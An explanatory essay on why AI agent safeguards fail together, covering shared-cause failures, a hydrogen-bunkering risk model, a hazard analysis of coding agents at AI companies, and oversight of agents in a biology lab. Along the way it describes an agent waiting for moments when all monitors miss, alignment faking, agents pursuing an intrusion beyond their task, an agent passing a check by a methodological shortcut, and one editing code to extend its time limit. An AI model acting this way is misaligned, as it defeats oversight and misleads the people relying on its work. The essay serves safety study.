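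0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 10 dangerous actions in 10,000.

Now suppose that one condition disables all three safeguards 5% of the time, while each still misses 10% overall. Let m be the miss rate of each safeguard the rest of the time. Then

0.10 = 0.05 + 0.95 × m, so m = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

If the misses are independent whenever the condition is absent, the joint miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

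or about 501 dangerous actions in 10,000. That is fifty times as many, although each safeguard would score the same as before if someone tested it alone.

| Number of safeguards | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

A fourth safeguard would barely reduce the joint miss rate. Halving the frequency of the shared condition would cut that rate to about 2.5%, if each safeguard still missed 10% overall.

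Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable, because they can defeat redundancy. Its examples include the Three Mile Island accident. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the electrical grid and nearly all the plant's backup power.

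Programs can share weaknesses even when different people write them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard parts of a problem. A recent replication used 48 programs from five AI coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and again found substantial overlap in their failures.

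The same applies when AI models check an agent's actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. However, the rule layer alone missed more than half of the test actions of a kind it did not target. Combining different kinds of safeguard therefore helped, but only where each was reasonably good at the task.

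In these figures, an action counts as caught if a safeguard refers it to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Counting referrals as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right count depends on whether a reviewer is available and has time to look.

Better models may not solve the problem. Two studies, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that more capable or accurate models make more similar mistakes. The second also found that models from the same developer share more errors. Checking a model's internal activity instead of its answers does not seem to make the checks' errors more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models and found that this method reduced the share of false claims accepted by both checks from 13.3% to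 9.1%. The checks improved because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as before.

### Shared causes in organisations and places

Organisations can create a shared cause of failure without changing the software. If one team writes the rules, instructs the AI monitor and trains the reviewers, a misunderstanding about what the agent may do can affect all three safeguards. A launch deadline can lead a single manager to relax the rules, raise the monitor's alarm threshold and give reviewers less time. Controls can also weaken gradually as people get used to an agent that rarely causes trouble.

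Local conditions can have the same effect. A filter, a monitor and a reviewer that all work mainly in English may miss the same dangerous request in another language. A network failure may cut off a remote monitor and a remote reviewer at once. This is inconvenient if the agent stops when it loses contact, but dangerous if it carries on without either safeguard.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe, most of them training methods, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The three cheapest techniques, which fit easily into the way companies already train models, shared almost all their weaknesses. Two others had fewer and different weaknesses, but would cost much more or produce less capable systems. An organisation unwilling to spend more or accept a less capable system may therefore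 end up with safeguards that fail together rather than independently. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on tests.

The usual remedy is to make the safeguards differ from one another. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) discusses safety at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where different technologies and power sources help keep one fault from disabling every protection. The laboratory's ATLAS detector also has a safety system that can shut equipment down independently of the routine controls. For an agent, the equivalent might be a fixed spending limit, a monitor from another developer and a reviewer who does not report to the team that wants the agent launched.

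Even then, someone has to estimate how often a shared cause will occur, and there is little data on rare causes. CERN's earlier risk analysis had set a maximum credible release of helium, but in 2008 an electrical fault caused a release well above it.

### Hydrogen bunkering and "The Missing Variable"

Most formal risk assessments have no explicit place for these organisational effects. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose adding one. The traditional definition lists possible accidents, with a scenario s, a likelihood f and consequences c for each. They multiply the whole list by a new variable called socio-technical alignment, or STA:

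R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

STA lies between 0 and 2. Values below 1 reduce the risk, a value of 1 leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 increase it. STA combines technical alignment (such as whether the system's limits are clear to its users), human alignment (such as operators' competence and trust) and organisational alignment (such as training and safety culture). All three must be good for STA to fall below 1.

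The example is bunkering, or fuelling a ship, with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Its warnings give operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. A traditional assessment would normally count these additions as reducing risk, because the AI system should miss fewer leaks.

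Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions could also increase the risk. Operators may not understand the monitor, may have more to attend to, and may not know what to do when the monitor and the AI system disagree. In a hypothetical example, the basic system misses 10% of dangerous leaks and operators ignore 2% of its warnings, so nobody acts on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8% of dangerous leaks. If the additions halve the missed leaks to 5%, but confusing alarms lead operators to ignore 10% of warnings, the figure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%. Both designs keep the emergency shutdown, but operators would have to rely on it more often with the additions.

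The mechanism is plausible, but STA cannot yet be measured. Flehmig and colleagues give no formula for combining its three parts, no data and no STA values for the two designs, and they say that the example is not enough for formal validation. They also do not justify the maximum of 2, which means poor alignment can at most double the risk, whereas a shared cause in the arithmetic above multiplied the joint miss rate by fifty.

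Multiplying by STA also risks double counting, because a traditional assessment can already include the chance that operators ignore a warning. The hypothetical calculation included that chance without a new variable. STA may therefore be more useful as a reminder to ask about training and workload than as a multiplier. It also has no separate component for environmental context, although the quality of the port's power supply or emergency services could matter as much as the operators' training.

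### An agent that looks for the shared weakness

The miss rates so far are averages over situations that nobody selected. Unlike failing equipment, a capable agent with bad goals might choose when to act. If all its safeguards miss harmful actions in the same 5% of situations, and the agent can recognise those situations and wait for them, the safeguards will miss close to 100% of its harmful actions. The essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* argues that a sufficiently capable adversary may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very strong layer would be better. On this view, the model's goals are the first priority, because an agent that does not want to cause harm will not look for situations where the safeguards fail.

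This is a serious objection to relying on layers. Yang's test included no adversary that adapted to the safeguards, so its reassuring result for rules combined with a judge may not hold against one. Dung and Mai judge that a model pretending to share human goals during training could undermine at least four of their seven techniques, which would make the model's goals a common cause of failure. The concern has some practical basis, since in the July 2026 intrusion OpenAI's agents continued an attack that they had recognised as outside their task.

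One reply is that the agent may not know where the gap is. The blog post *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) accepts that a powerful misaligned system might defeat every safeguard at once, but argues that it would not know exactly which safeguards it faced. If the agent cannot tell when its safeguards would miss an attempt, its chance of success on one attempt stays near 5%. That helps only if the organisation acts on the first alarm. If it doesn't, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the agent is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, reaching the same odds would take almost 700.

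Another reply is that nobody can be sure that a model's goals are good. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites proofs that no general procedure can certify this for every system and situation. Großmann adds that a model that goes wrong once in a million uses will do so about a thousand times in a billion. Agents that behave well individually may also not do so in groups. In one experiment Großmann describes, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although all the agents used models trained on the same written principles. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind likewise expects training to leave some gaps, and recommends treating the model like an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

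These replies show that good goals are not enough, but they do not establish that safeguards would be sufficient. The proofs concern the worst case, so builders may still be able to make particular models trustworthy for particular uses. Similar proofs apply to monitors, since no general procedure can decide, for every possible action, whether it will cause harm. An agent may also learn about its safeguards over time, which weakens the argument that relies on the agent not knowing about them.

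The objection is strongest for a very capable agent with wide permissions, monitored by similar models. In that case, bad goals reduce the value of every other safeguard, which is a clear case of the interaction reading. The objection is weaker for an agent that can do little damage whatever its goals. An organisation that deploys someone else's model usually has little control over its goals, but it can decide what the agent can access. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, even if nobody recognises a bad action in time. This protection is lost if someone grants the access later, when the agent has been working well and the restriction has become a nuisance.

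## A hazard analysis of coding agents inside an AI company

An AI company that uses its own coding agents cannot easily protect itself by restricting their access, because they need broad access to do their work. The agents change shared code, run experiments and operate infrastructure, and they may be able to alter the systems that train, test or monitor them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś used three safety engineering methods to look for hazards in this use of agents.

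Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. The definition does not require an agent with bad goals or a permanent takeover. Ordinary sloppiness counts, but only if it plausibly contributes to that state.

The company they analyse is a composite reconstructed from public documents, and it already has substantial safeguards. AI monitors read the agents' sessions, people review code before it joins the shared codebase, unusual commands need human approval, and some agents work in sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. In the source documents, OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts went to further investigation over five months.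 At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly thirty summaries of flagged activity a week.

### Why fault trees and probabilities did not fit

A numerical risk model splits a threat into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. This can work for cyberattacks, because security researchers have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of records. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still immature. The uncertainties would also multiply. If a scenario had four steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the combined figure could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

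Fault trees start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Event trees work forward from a trigger, and bow-tie diagrams combine the two. Carlucci and colleagues decided against all three because these methods trace accidents to failing parts and need an identifiable trigger, whereas people could lose control gradually while every part works. They rejected failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail, for much the same reason.

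The objection to fault trees is slightly too strong, since an analyst can enter a slow decision or a misread alarm as a failure. But somebody has to think of that failure first, and a fault tree is little help with a rule that gradually becomes unsuitable.

### STECA: controls without named owners

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a plan before the details of the system exist. It needs a "concept of operations", a document describing who controls what. AI companies do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports and from enacted law. For each control, they recorded who acts, what the action is, which process it affects and what feedback comes back. They left an entry blank where the documents lacked the information, and treated the blank as a finding.

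The result has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, with about 50 points at which the plan is incomplete or inconsistent. The documents describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, and the problems there are mostly about quantity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. They are much thinner on governance. Four actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
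- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so outsiders might reasonably expect to find out who is responsible for them.

The documents also identify the mechanisms that enforce rules, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes and revises the rules. Suppose a team adds one exception a week to the list of permitted commands. A reviewer might be right to approve each one, but after a year nobody has judged the resulting exceptions, about fifty of them, together.

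The safety officer may widen deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but according to Carlucci and colleagues, nobody has matching authority to narrow it. Their table of controls partly contradicts this, because it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap is therefore narrower than they suggest. The documents name someone who can restrict deployment in general, but nobody who must pause a model already in use when something seems wrong.

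Carlucci and colleagues note that a blank in the table does not prove that a company has no owner for the task. A real company could also have more gaps than the imaginary composite, which counts a control as present even if only one company describes it. The analysis also left out some relevant documents. For example, it used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework but not its *Frontier Governance Framework*, although the two together describe the company's practices.

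### STPA: a stop command that arrives too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that grew out of Leveson's theory of control loops. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control loops and check each control action for the kinds of error Leveson describes, such as acting too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

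The loops in this case connect a safety and security team, a software engineer, the coding agent and the codebase. The agent sits in the middle, since people control it and it controls the code. One chain runs as follows:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's infrastructure or codebase |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
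| Control action | The safety team stops a running copy of the agent |
| Unsafe form | The stop comes after the agent has already produced harmful output |
| Possible causes | Slow internal approval; a delayed alert; an alert buried in routine data; output that automated systems have already passed on |
| Requirement | Keep safeguards at least equal to the model's capabilities; on finding a mismatch, strengthen them or restrict the model |

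In such a case, the monitor may raise a correct alarm, the team may understand it and the stop command may work, but the delays between these steps cause harm. A search for broken parts would miss those delays.

A hypothetical calculation shows where that time goes. Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds. An alert reaches a person after 30 minutes, which is roughly the delay that OpenAI reported in March 2026. Approval takes ten minutes, and the command then takes 35 seconds, the maximum that OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) gives for halting model output once someone has decided to intervene. The total is

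1,800 + 600 + 35 = 2,435 seconds

or more than 240 actions. Making the command instantaneous would save only three or four of them. A fast stop button is still valuable, particularly once people know that something is wrong, but most of the delay lies in noticing and deciding. The real delay could also be longer, because the 30 minutes start only when the interaction ends.

Carlucci and colleagues also list the hazard that the agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. This hazard fits a late stop better, but their table does not connect the two. The omission matters in practice because this hazard has a more direct remedy, which is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight has caught up. The omission also illustrates a limit they acknowledge, that the method depends on judgement and other analysts with the same documents would probably draw different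 loops and find different hazards.

The volume of results is also a difficulty. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items in an STPA can grow exponentially, and proposes that language models take over some of the repetitive work. Carlucci and colleagues did this by having a language model generate about 250 scenarios, which they checked, and a second copy of it group them into 35 general types. Some types are familiar from other industries, such as each controller assuming that another will deal with the problem. Others are specific to software, such as an engineer withdrawing an agent's permission while a stored credential still gives it access. A language model used to imagine how language models could go wrong may share their blind spots, and Carlucci and colleagues present the results as candidates rather than a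 complete list.

The hazard analysis gives no probabilities and does not rank the scenarios, because that would require incident histories and review data that only the companies have. This is honest to outside readers, but a manager with a limited budget still has to work out which of the 35 types to fix first.

Other researchers have found STPA reasonably easy to apply to AI. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which focused on the loss of sensitive information, recommends that companies start with one or two people and a single threat, and publish their method. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which Fillingham co-wrote, tried a related framework on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chats for bomb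 threats. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) used software outages to teach the method at a workshop in March 2026. This work suggests that trying STPA takes little effort, but it doesn't establish that companies using it have fewer accidents.

### FRAM: safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with accidents in which nothing has clearly failed. Analysts break work into functions, which are activities such as writing code or reviewing it. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions it needs before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever controls it, and its timing. Two functions are coupled when the output of one supplies the input, precondition, resource, control or timing of the other. Analysts then ask what happens if several functions vary at once, each within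 its normal range. Hollnagel calls the combined effect resonance.

Carlucci and colleagues use six functions:

| Function | Who or what performs it | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with an agent | Developer | Precise or vague instructions; careful or reflexive approvals |
| Write and run code | Agent | Sound code or a subtle defect; an accurate or misleading explanation |
| Integrate changes | Automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer | Close examination or a quick approval |
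| Monitor the agent | AI monitor and human analysts | A correct or mistaken risk score, on time or late |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| Set rules, permissions and alert thresholds | Safety team and leadership | Treated as stable, except over months |

Two couplings matter most. First, the reviewer of a change must combine the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's score, but the score may arrive after the change has gone through. Second, the people who set the rules influence the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor, so their decisions could be a common cause of failure.

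Carlucci and colleagues derive four patterns from these couplings. They had no operational data, so they do not claim that any of the patterns has occurred. Studies of code review outside the leading AI companies offer some indirect evidence.

In **correlated drift**, each safeguard weakens for a sensible reason. Engineers grant exceptions so work can continue, analysts delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while agents write more and more code. The safeguards all weaken together because everyone is responding to the same pressures.

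*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents part of this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

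The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but there were far more to read. If the percentages and the volume figure use the same baseline, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original total volume to about 99% (0.32 × 3.1 ≈ 0.99).

However, the company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. Automated review may have been good enough, or the defects may take longer to appear, and He and colleagues caution that reversals miss many kinds of problem. Because their study covers only review, it supports the claim that there can be more changes than people can review carefully, but not the larger claim that permissions, monitoring and review all loosen together.

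Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. For code with no detected use of AI, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share that another person reviewed stayed near 80%. But by June 2026 the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level, and to 36% for AI-assisted code. Larger changes may need fewer comments per line, so this is only a rough sign of declining attention. Adding AI reviewers may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no sign that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up, although developers with too much to review may be more likely to use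 it.

A **model swap** creates the mismatch immediately, because the company upgrades the agent while the monitors and thresholds still suit the previous model. OpenAI reports that when it replayed a small set of cases in which a model had taken misaligned actions during internal use, new safeguards caught considerably more of them. This is consistent with monitoring that lagged behind the model, but a few selected cases cannot show how often that happens.

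**Codebase saturation** is slower. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so its earlier work becomes the context for its later work. Tests and documentation also increasingly reflect its judgement. For example, an agent that tends to treat a security check as unnecessary may leave it out of both the code and the tests that should detect the omission. After enough repetitions, code without the check looks normal to reviewers and monitors too.

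The conditions for this pattern exist. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. To investigate whether the agents' habits accumulate in the tests, someone could keep a set of tests that no agent has written or seen, and check whether agent-written code fails them more often over time.

In **rationale-anchored review**, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may look for signs that the code does what the agent intended, and not ask whether that was the right thing to do. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that human review of agent-written code tends to become a rubber stamp because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort.

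The available evidence fits poorly with the idea that reviewers rubber-stamp AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-generated code than over human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. These reviewers were clearly engaged, but they may still have accepted the agent's framing of the task. A better test would be to plant defects in code, show the agent's explanation to only half the reviewers, and compare how many defects each group finds.

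In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. For those changes, the lack of a reviewer is a bigger problem than anchoring.

Carlucci and colleagues had to adapt FRAM. Its standard form assumes that machines behave consistently and people vary, but a coding agent can vary as much as a person while working much faster. FRAM is also meant for studying how people actually work, but the analysis relied on public documents, which describe how a company says the work should go. To their credit, they report discarding two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

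A more serious limitation is that FRAM assumes everyone, including the agent, is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately looks for weakened safeguards. The four patterns could make such an agent more dangerous because each weakens the safeguards against it, but the analysis cannot estimate by how much.

### What a test of the model would miss

Two companies could deploy the same model with very different results. At one, a duty officer can stop any agent immediately, and someone reviews its permissions every month. At the other, stopping an agent requires a committee's approval, and nobody removes old permissions. The model would get the same score at both companies on a test of its capabilities or its inclination to deceive. Such a test could not detect a missing owner, a slow approval or an alert threshold that somebody raised last month,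 because none of these is a property of the model.

This approach still needs model tests. Judging whether safeguards match a model's capabilities requires measuring those capabilities, and a new measurement may be the first sign that the safeguards are out of date. Carlucci and colleagues therefore present their methods as an addition to model tests.

The researchers did not compare their findings with what an experienced operations manager would have listed without a formal method. Such a manager might have quickly named both overtrust in automation and slow approvals, since these are well-known problems. The methods may be most useful for the tedious work of going through every control and asking who owns it, what feedback that person gets and how quickly.

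In the model-swap pattern, a more capable model makes the company less safe until someone updates the monitoring, so the effect of a technical change depends on the organisation around it. This is a plausible example of the interaction reading of the socio-technical argument, but it is deduced from a reconstructed company. Environmental context, the third factor in the argument, plays little part because the analysis draws its boundary around the company and includes the outside world mainly as a source of legal duties.

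### Disclosure in two tiers

An organisation can answer the questions that STECA and STPA raise by describing its controls properly: who owns each one, who can overrule whom, and what feedback they receive. The patterns that FRAM reveals need a different kind of evidence, because a control can match its description exactly and still have become ineffective. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to report operational metrics at regular intervals. Their examples include:

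- the share of agent activity that monitoring covers
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, with samples of review quality
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

Publishing all of this would reveal to attackers where the safeguards are weakest. Under the proposed solution, the public would see aggregated or redacted figures in safety reports, while a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted outside firm, would see the complete data under confidentiality.

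The auditor's tier matters because averages can hide the important cases. If monitoring covers 99.9% of a million sessions, it misses 1,000, and the public documents suggest that the gaps occur mostly in unusual or local set-ups. A public figure of 99.9% would be accurate and reassuring, but only the detailed data would show whether the missed sessions included agents with wide permissions. The choice of metric also matters. At He and colleagues' company, the count of merged pull requests showed that the productivity drive was succeeding but not that human review was thinning.

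Companies have begun some of this disclosure. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described the standard of aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much research their agents do and how often people intervene. Neither company has said what figures would make it slow down, and the figures don't measure whether staff understand what the agents have built.

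Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could provide the second tier. Bodkin and colleagues propose that such evaluators examine people as well as records. In their comprehension audits, the staff responsible for a piece of work would explain it to an auditor without help from AI, and development that depends on the work would stop if they could not. Nobody has piloted these audits. If a tenth of the work would fail, a pilot would need at least 22 audits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90).

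A confidential tier also requires the public to trust the auditor. There are few leading AI companies, and an auditor that depends on them for income or continued access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues think mandatory audits are a strong protection against this if the company cannot choose its auditor.

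## Human oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory

A company can assign someone to check an agent's work without knowing whether that person can tell good work from bad. Passi and Singh (2026) examined this problem through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The research institute Data & Society published their study, *The Oversight Fallacy*, in July 2026. The laboratory's team of biologists and computer scientists was testing how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks.

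The team turns pieces of laboratory work, such as running an analysis or plotting a graph, into repeatable tasks. It gives these to coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and compares the results across agents, versions and wordings of the instructions. Nobody watches the agents continuously, but the researchers examine the outputs, logs and failures afterwards and ask whether a scientist would accept the method as well as the answer.

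### A correct answer from one fly

One task used video of fruit flies moving while a small light switched on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The laboratory usually calculates the averages for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent's figures fell within the allowed margin of error, so it would have passed if judged only on its output.

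When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong." By ignoring the differences between flies, the agent discarded the information scientists need to judge how far they can trust the average.

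To see how easily such luck can occur, suppose the flies' speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres per second, and the test accepts any answer within 1 millimetre per second of the average. The speed of one fly picked at random would pass about 26% of the time. The same shortcut would pass on all of five separate groups of flies only about 0.1% of the time (0.26⁵ ≈ 0.001). The team could therefore have caught it by testing the agent on more data, without reading any logs. But a scientist who uses an agent on a new experiment has no correct answer to compare its result with, so they can only check its method.

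### Delegating an action and delegating discretion

An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does. In the fly task, the goal was clear and the answer was acceptable, but the agent left out a necessary step. They also cite the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

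Someone who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion over how to reach it, as well as the actions themselves. An airbag also acts without human approval, but its designers decided in advance when it should inflate. In science, the agent's judgement is part of the evidence, because a result depends on choices such as which measurements to exclude.

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they do not settle how it should use its discretion. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. The agent that relied on one fly could likewise do so without any improper access.

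### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires four things:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** the user can direct the work, for example by limiting tools or ruling out certain actions.
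- **Timely intervention:** the user can pause, correct or reverse the work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. According to Passi and Singh, builders still focus on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a clear account of what the agent has done.

A user can audit the work afterwards, monitor it as it happens or steer the agent beforehand. Each condition can fail at each of these points:

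| Condition | Auditing afterwards | Monitoring during the work | Steering beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Records may not explain why the agent chose a tool or ignored a limit | The user may not know which changes matter | The user has to foresee mistakes and understand the settings |
| Observation | Logs are long and scattered | Plans change faster than a person can follow | The user can see only a plan, which may change |
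| Control | The agent has already acted | The user has to approve steps without enough information | Short instructions leave too much to the agent, and full ones take too much work |
| Timely intervention | The damage may be permanent | The agent may have moved on before the user understands | Precautions cover only the failures that someone expected |

Even a simple task can produce a record that is tedious to audit. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents whose birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour. An agent's own explanation would be shorter, but it may be inaccurate and risks anchoring the reviewer.

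The laboratory provides an example of a mistake that is easy to overlook when monitoring an agent. One task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The agent had to calculate the leg's speed, smooth out the noise, apply a cutoff and keep only the periods when a second file showed that the fly was walking. As a quick check, Ryo used a graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks.

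Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that combines files from both without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. If each swing and stance lasted ten frames, one label in ten would be wrong, yet the code would still run, the legs would alternate and the graph would look plausible. Passi and Singh do not tie this error to a particular run, and the team was not watching an agent live. The example therefore supports their point that people need a few well-chosen signals, but it provides little evidence of how well anyone can monitor an agent at work.

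The team debated steering, or how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps and helper code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution", so that the test would measure the scientists' work rather than the agent's. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Giving away the method is not a problem outside a test, although someone still has to write it down.

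### Reliable agents and moral crumple zones

Passi and Singh argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because it makes people complacent. The reliable agent can still be safer. Suppose an unreliable agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. A better agent makes 10 mistakes in the same number of tasks, and its complacent reviewer catches only 20%, so 8 get through. The better agent is safer unless the organisation responds by giving it three times as many tasks, or tasks where mistakes do more harm.

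In this example, better technology weakens oversight. The simple formulas for the socio-technical argument omit this effect because they treat technical robustness and organisational governance as separate inputs. A planner who improves the agent and assumes that review will stay as good as before will overestimate the gain.

If the reviewer misses a mistake, the organisation may still hold the reviewer responsible. Passi and Singh describe this using the term "moral crumple zone", from a 2019 article by Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure that others did more to cause, which protects the system and its builders. The operator of Uber's test car is only a partial example because she was partly at fault herself.

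The problem predates language-model agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded from earlier research that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that their planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm.

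### What builders and deployers should do

Passi and Singh want to move the burden from users to builders and deployers. They ask builders to make an agent's work easier to inspect and direct, for example by letting a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Controls should come with guidance on what they do. The amount of detail should suit the task and the user, so an expert doing high-stakes work may need the full record, while a beginner may need alerts and a summary.

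Deployers have to give people the time and power to use these features. Passi and Singh recommend that they:

- secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before adopting an agent
- count unsound methods as reportable incidents, along with security breaches
- name who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand a rerun, and give those people time and training
- set up review by teams and by the organisation, so that oversight does not end with the individual user

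Oversight depends on the vendor to include the necessary records in its product, since a laboratory cannot easily add missing ones, and on the laboratory to give researchers time to read them.

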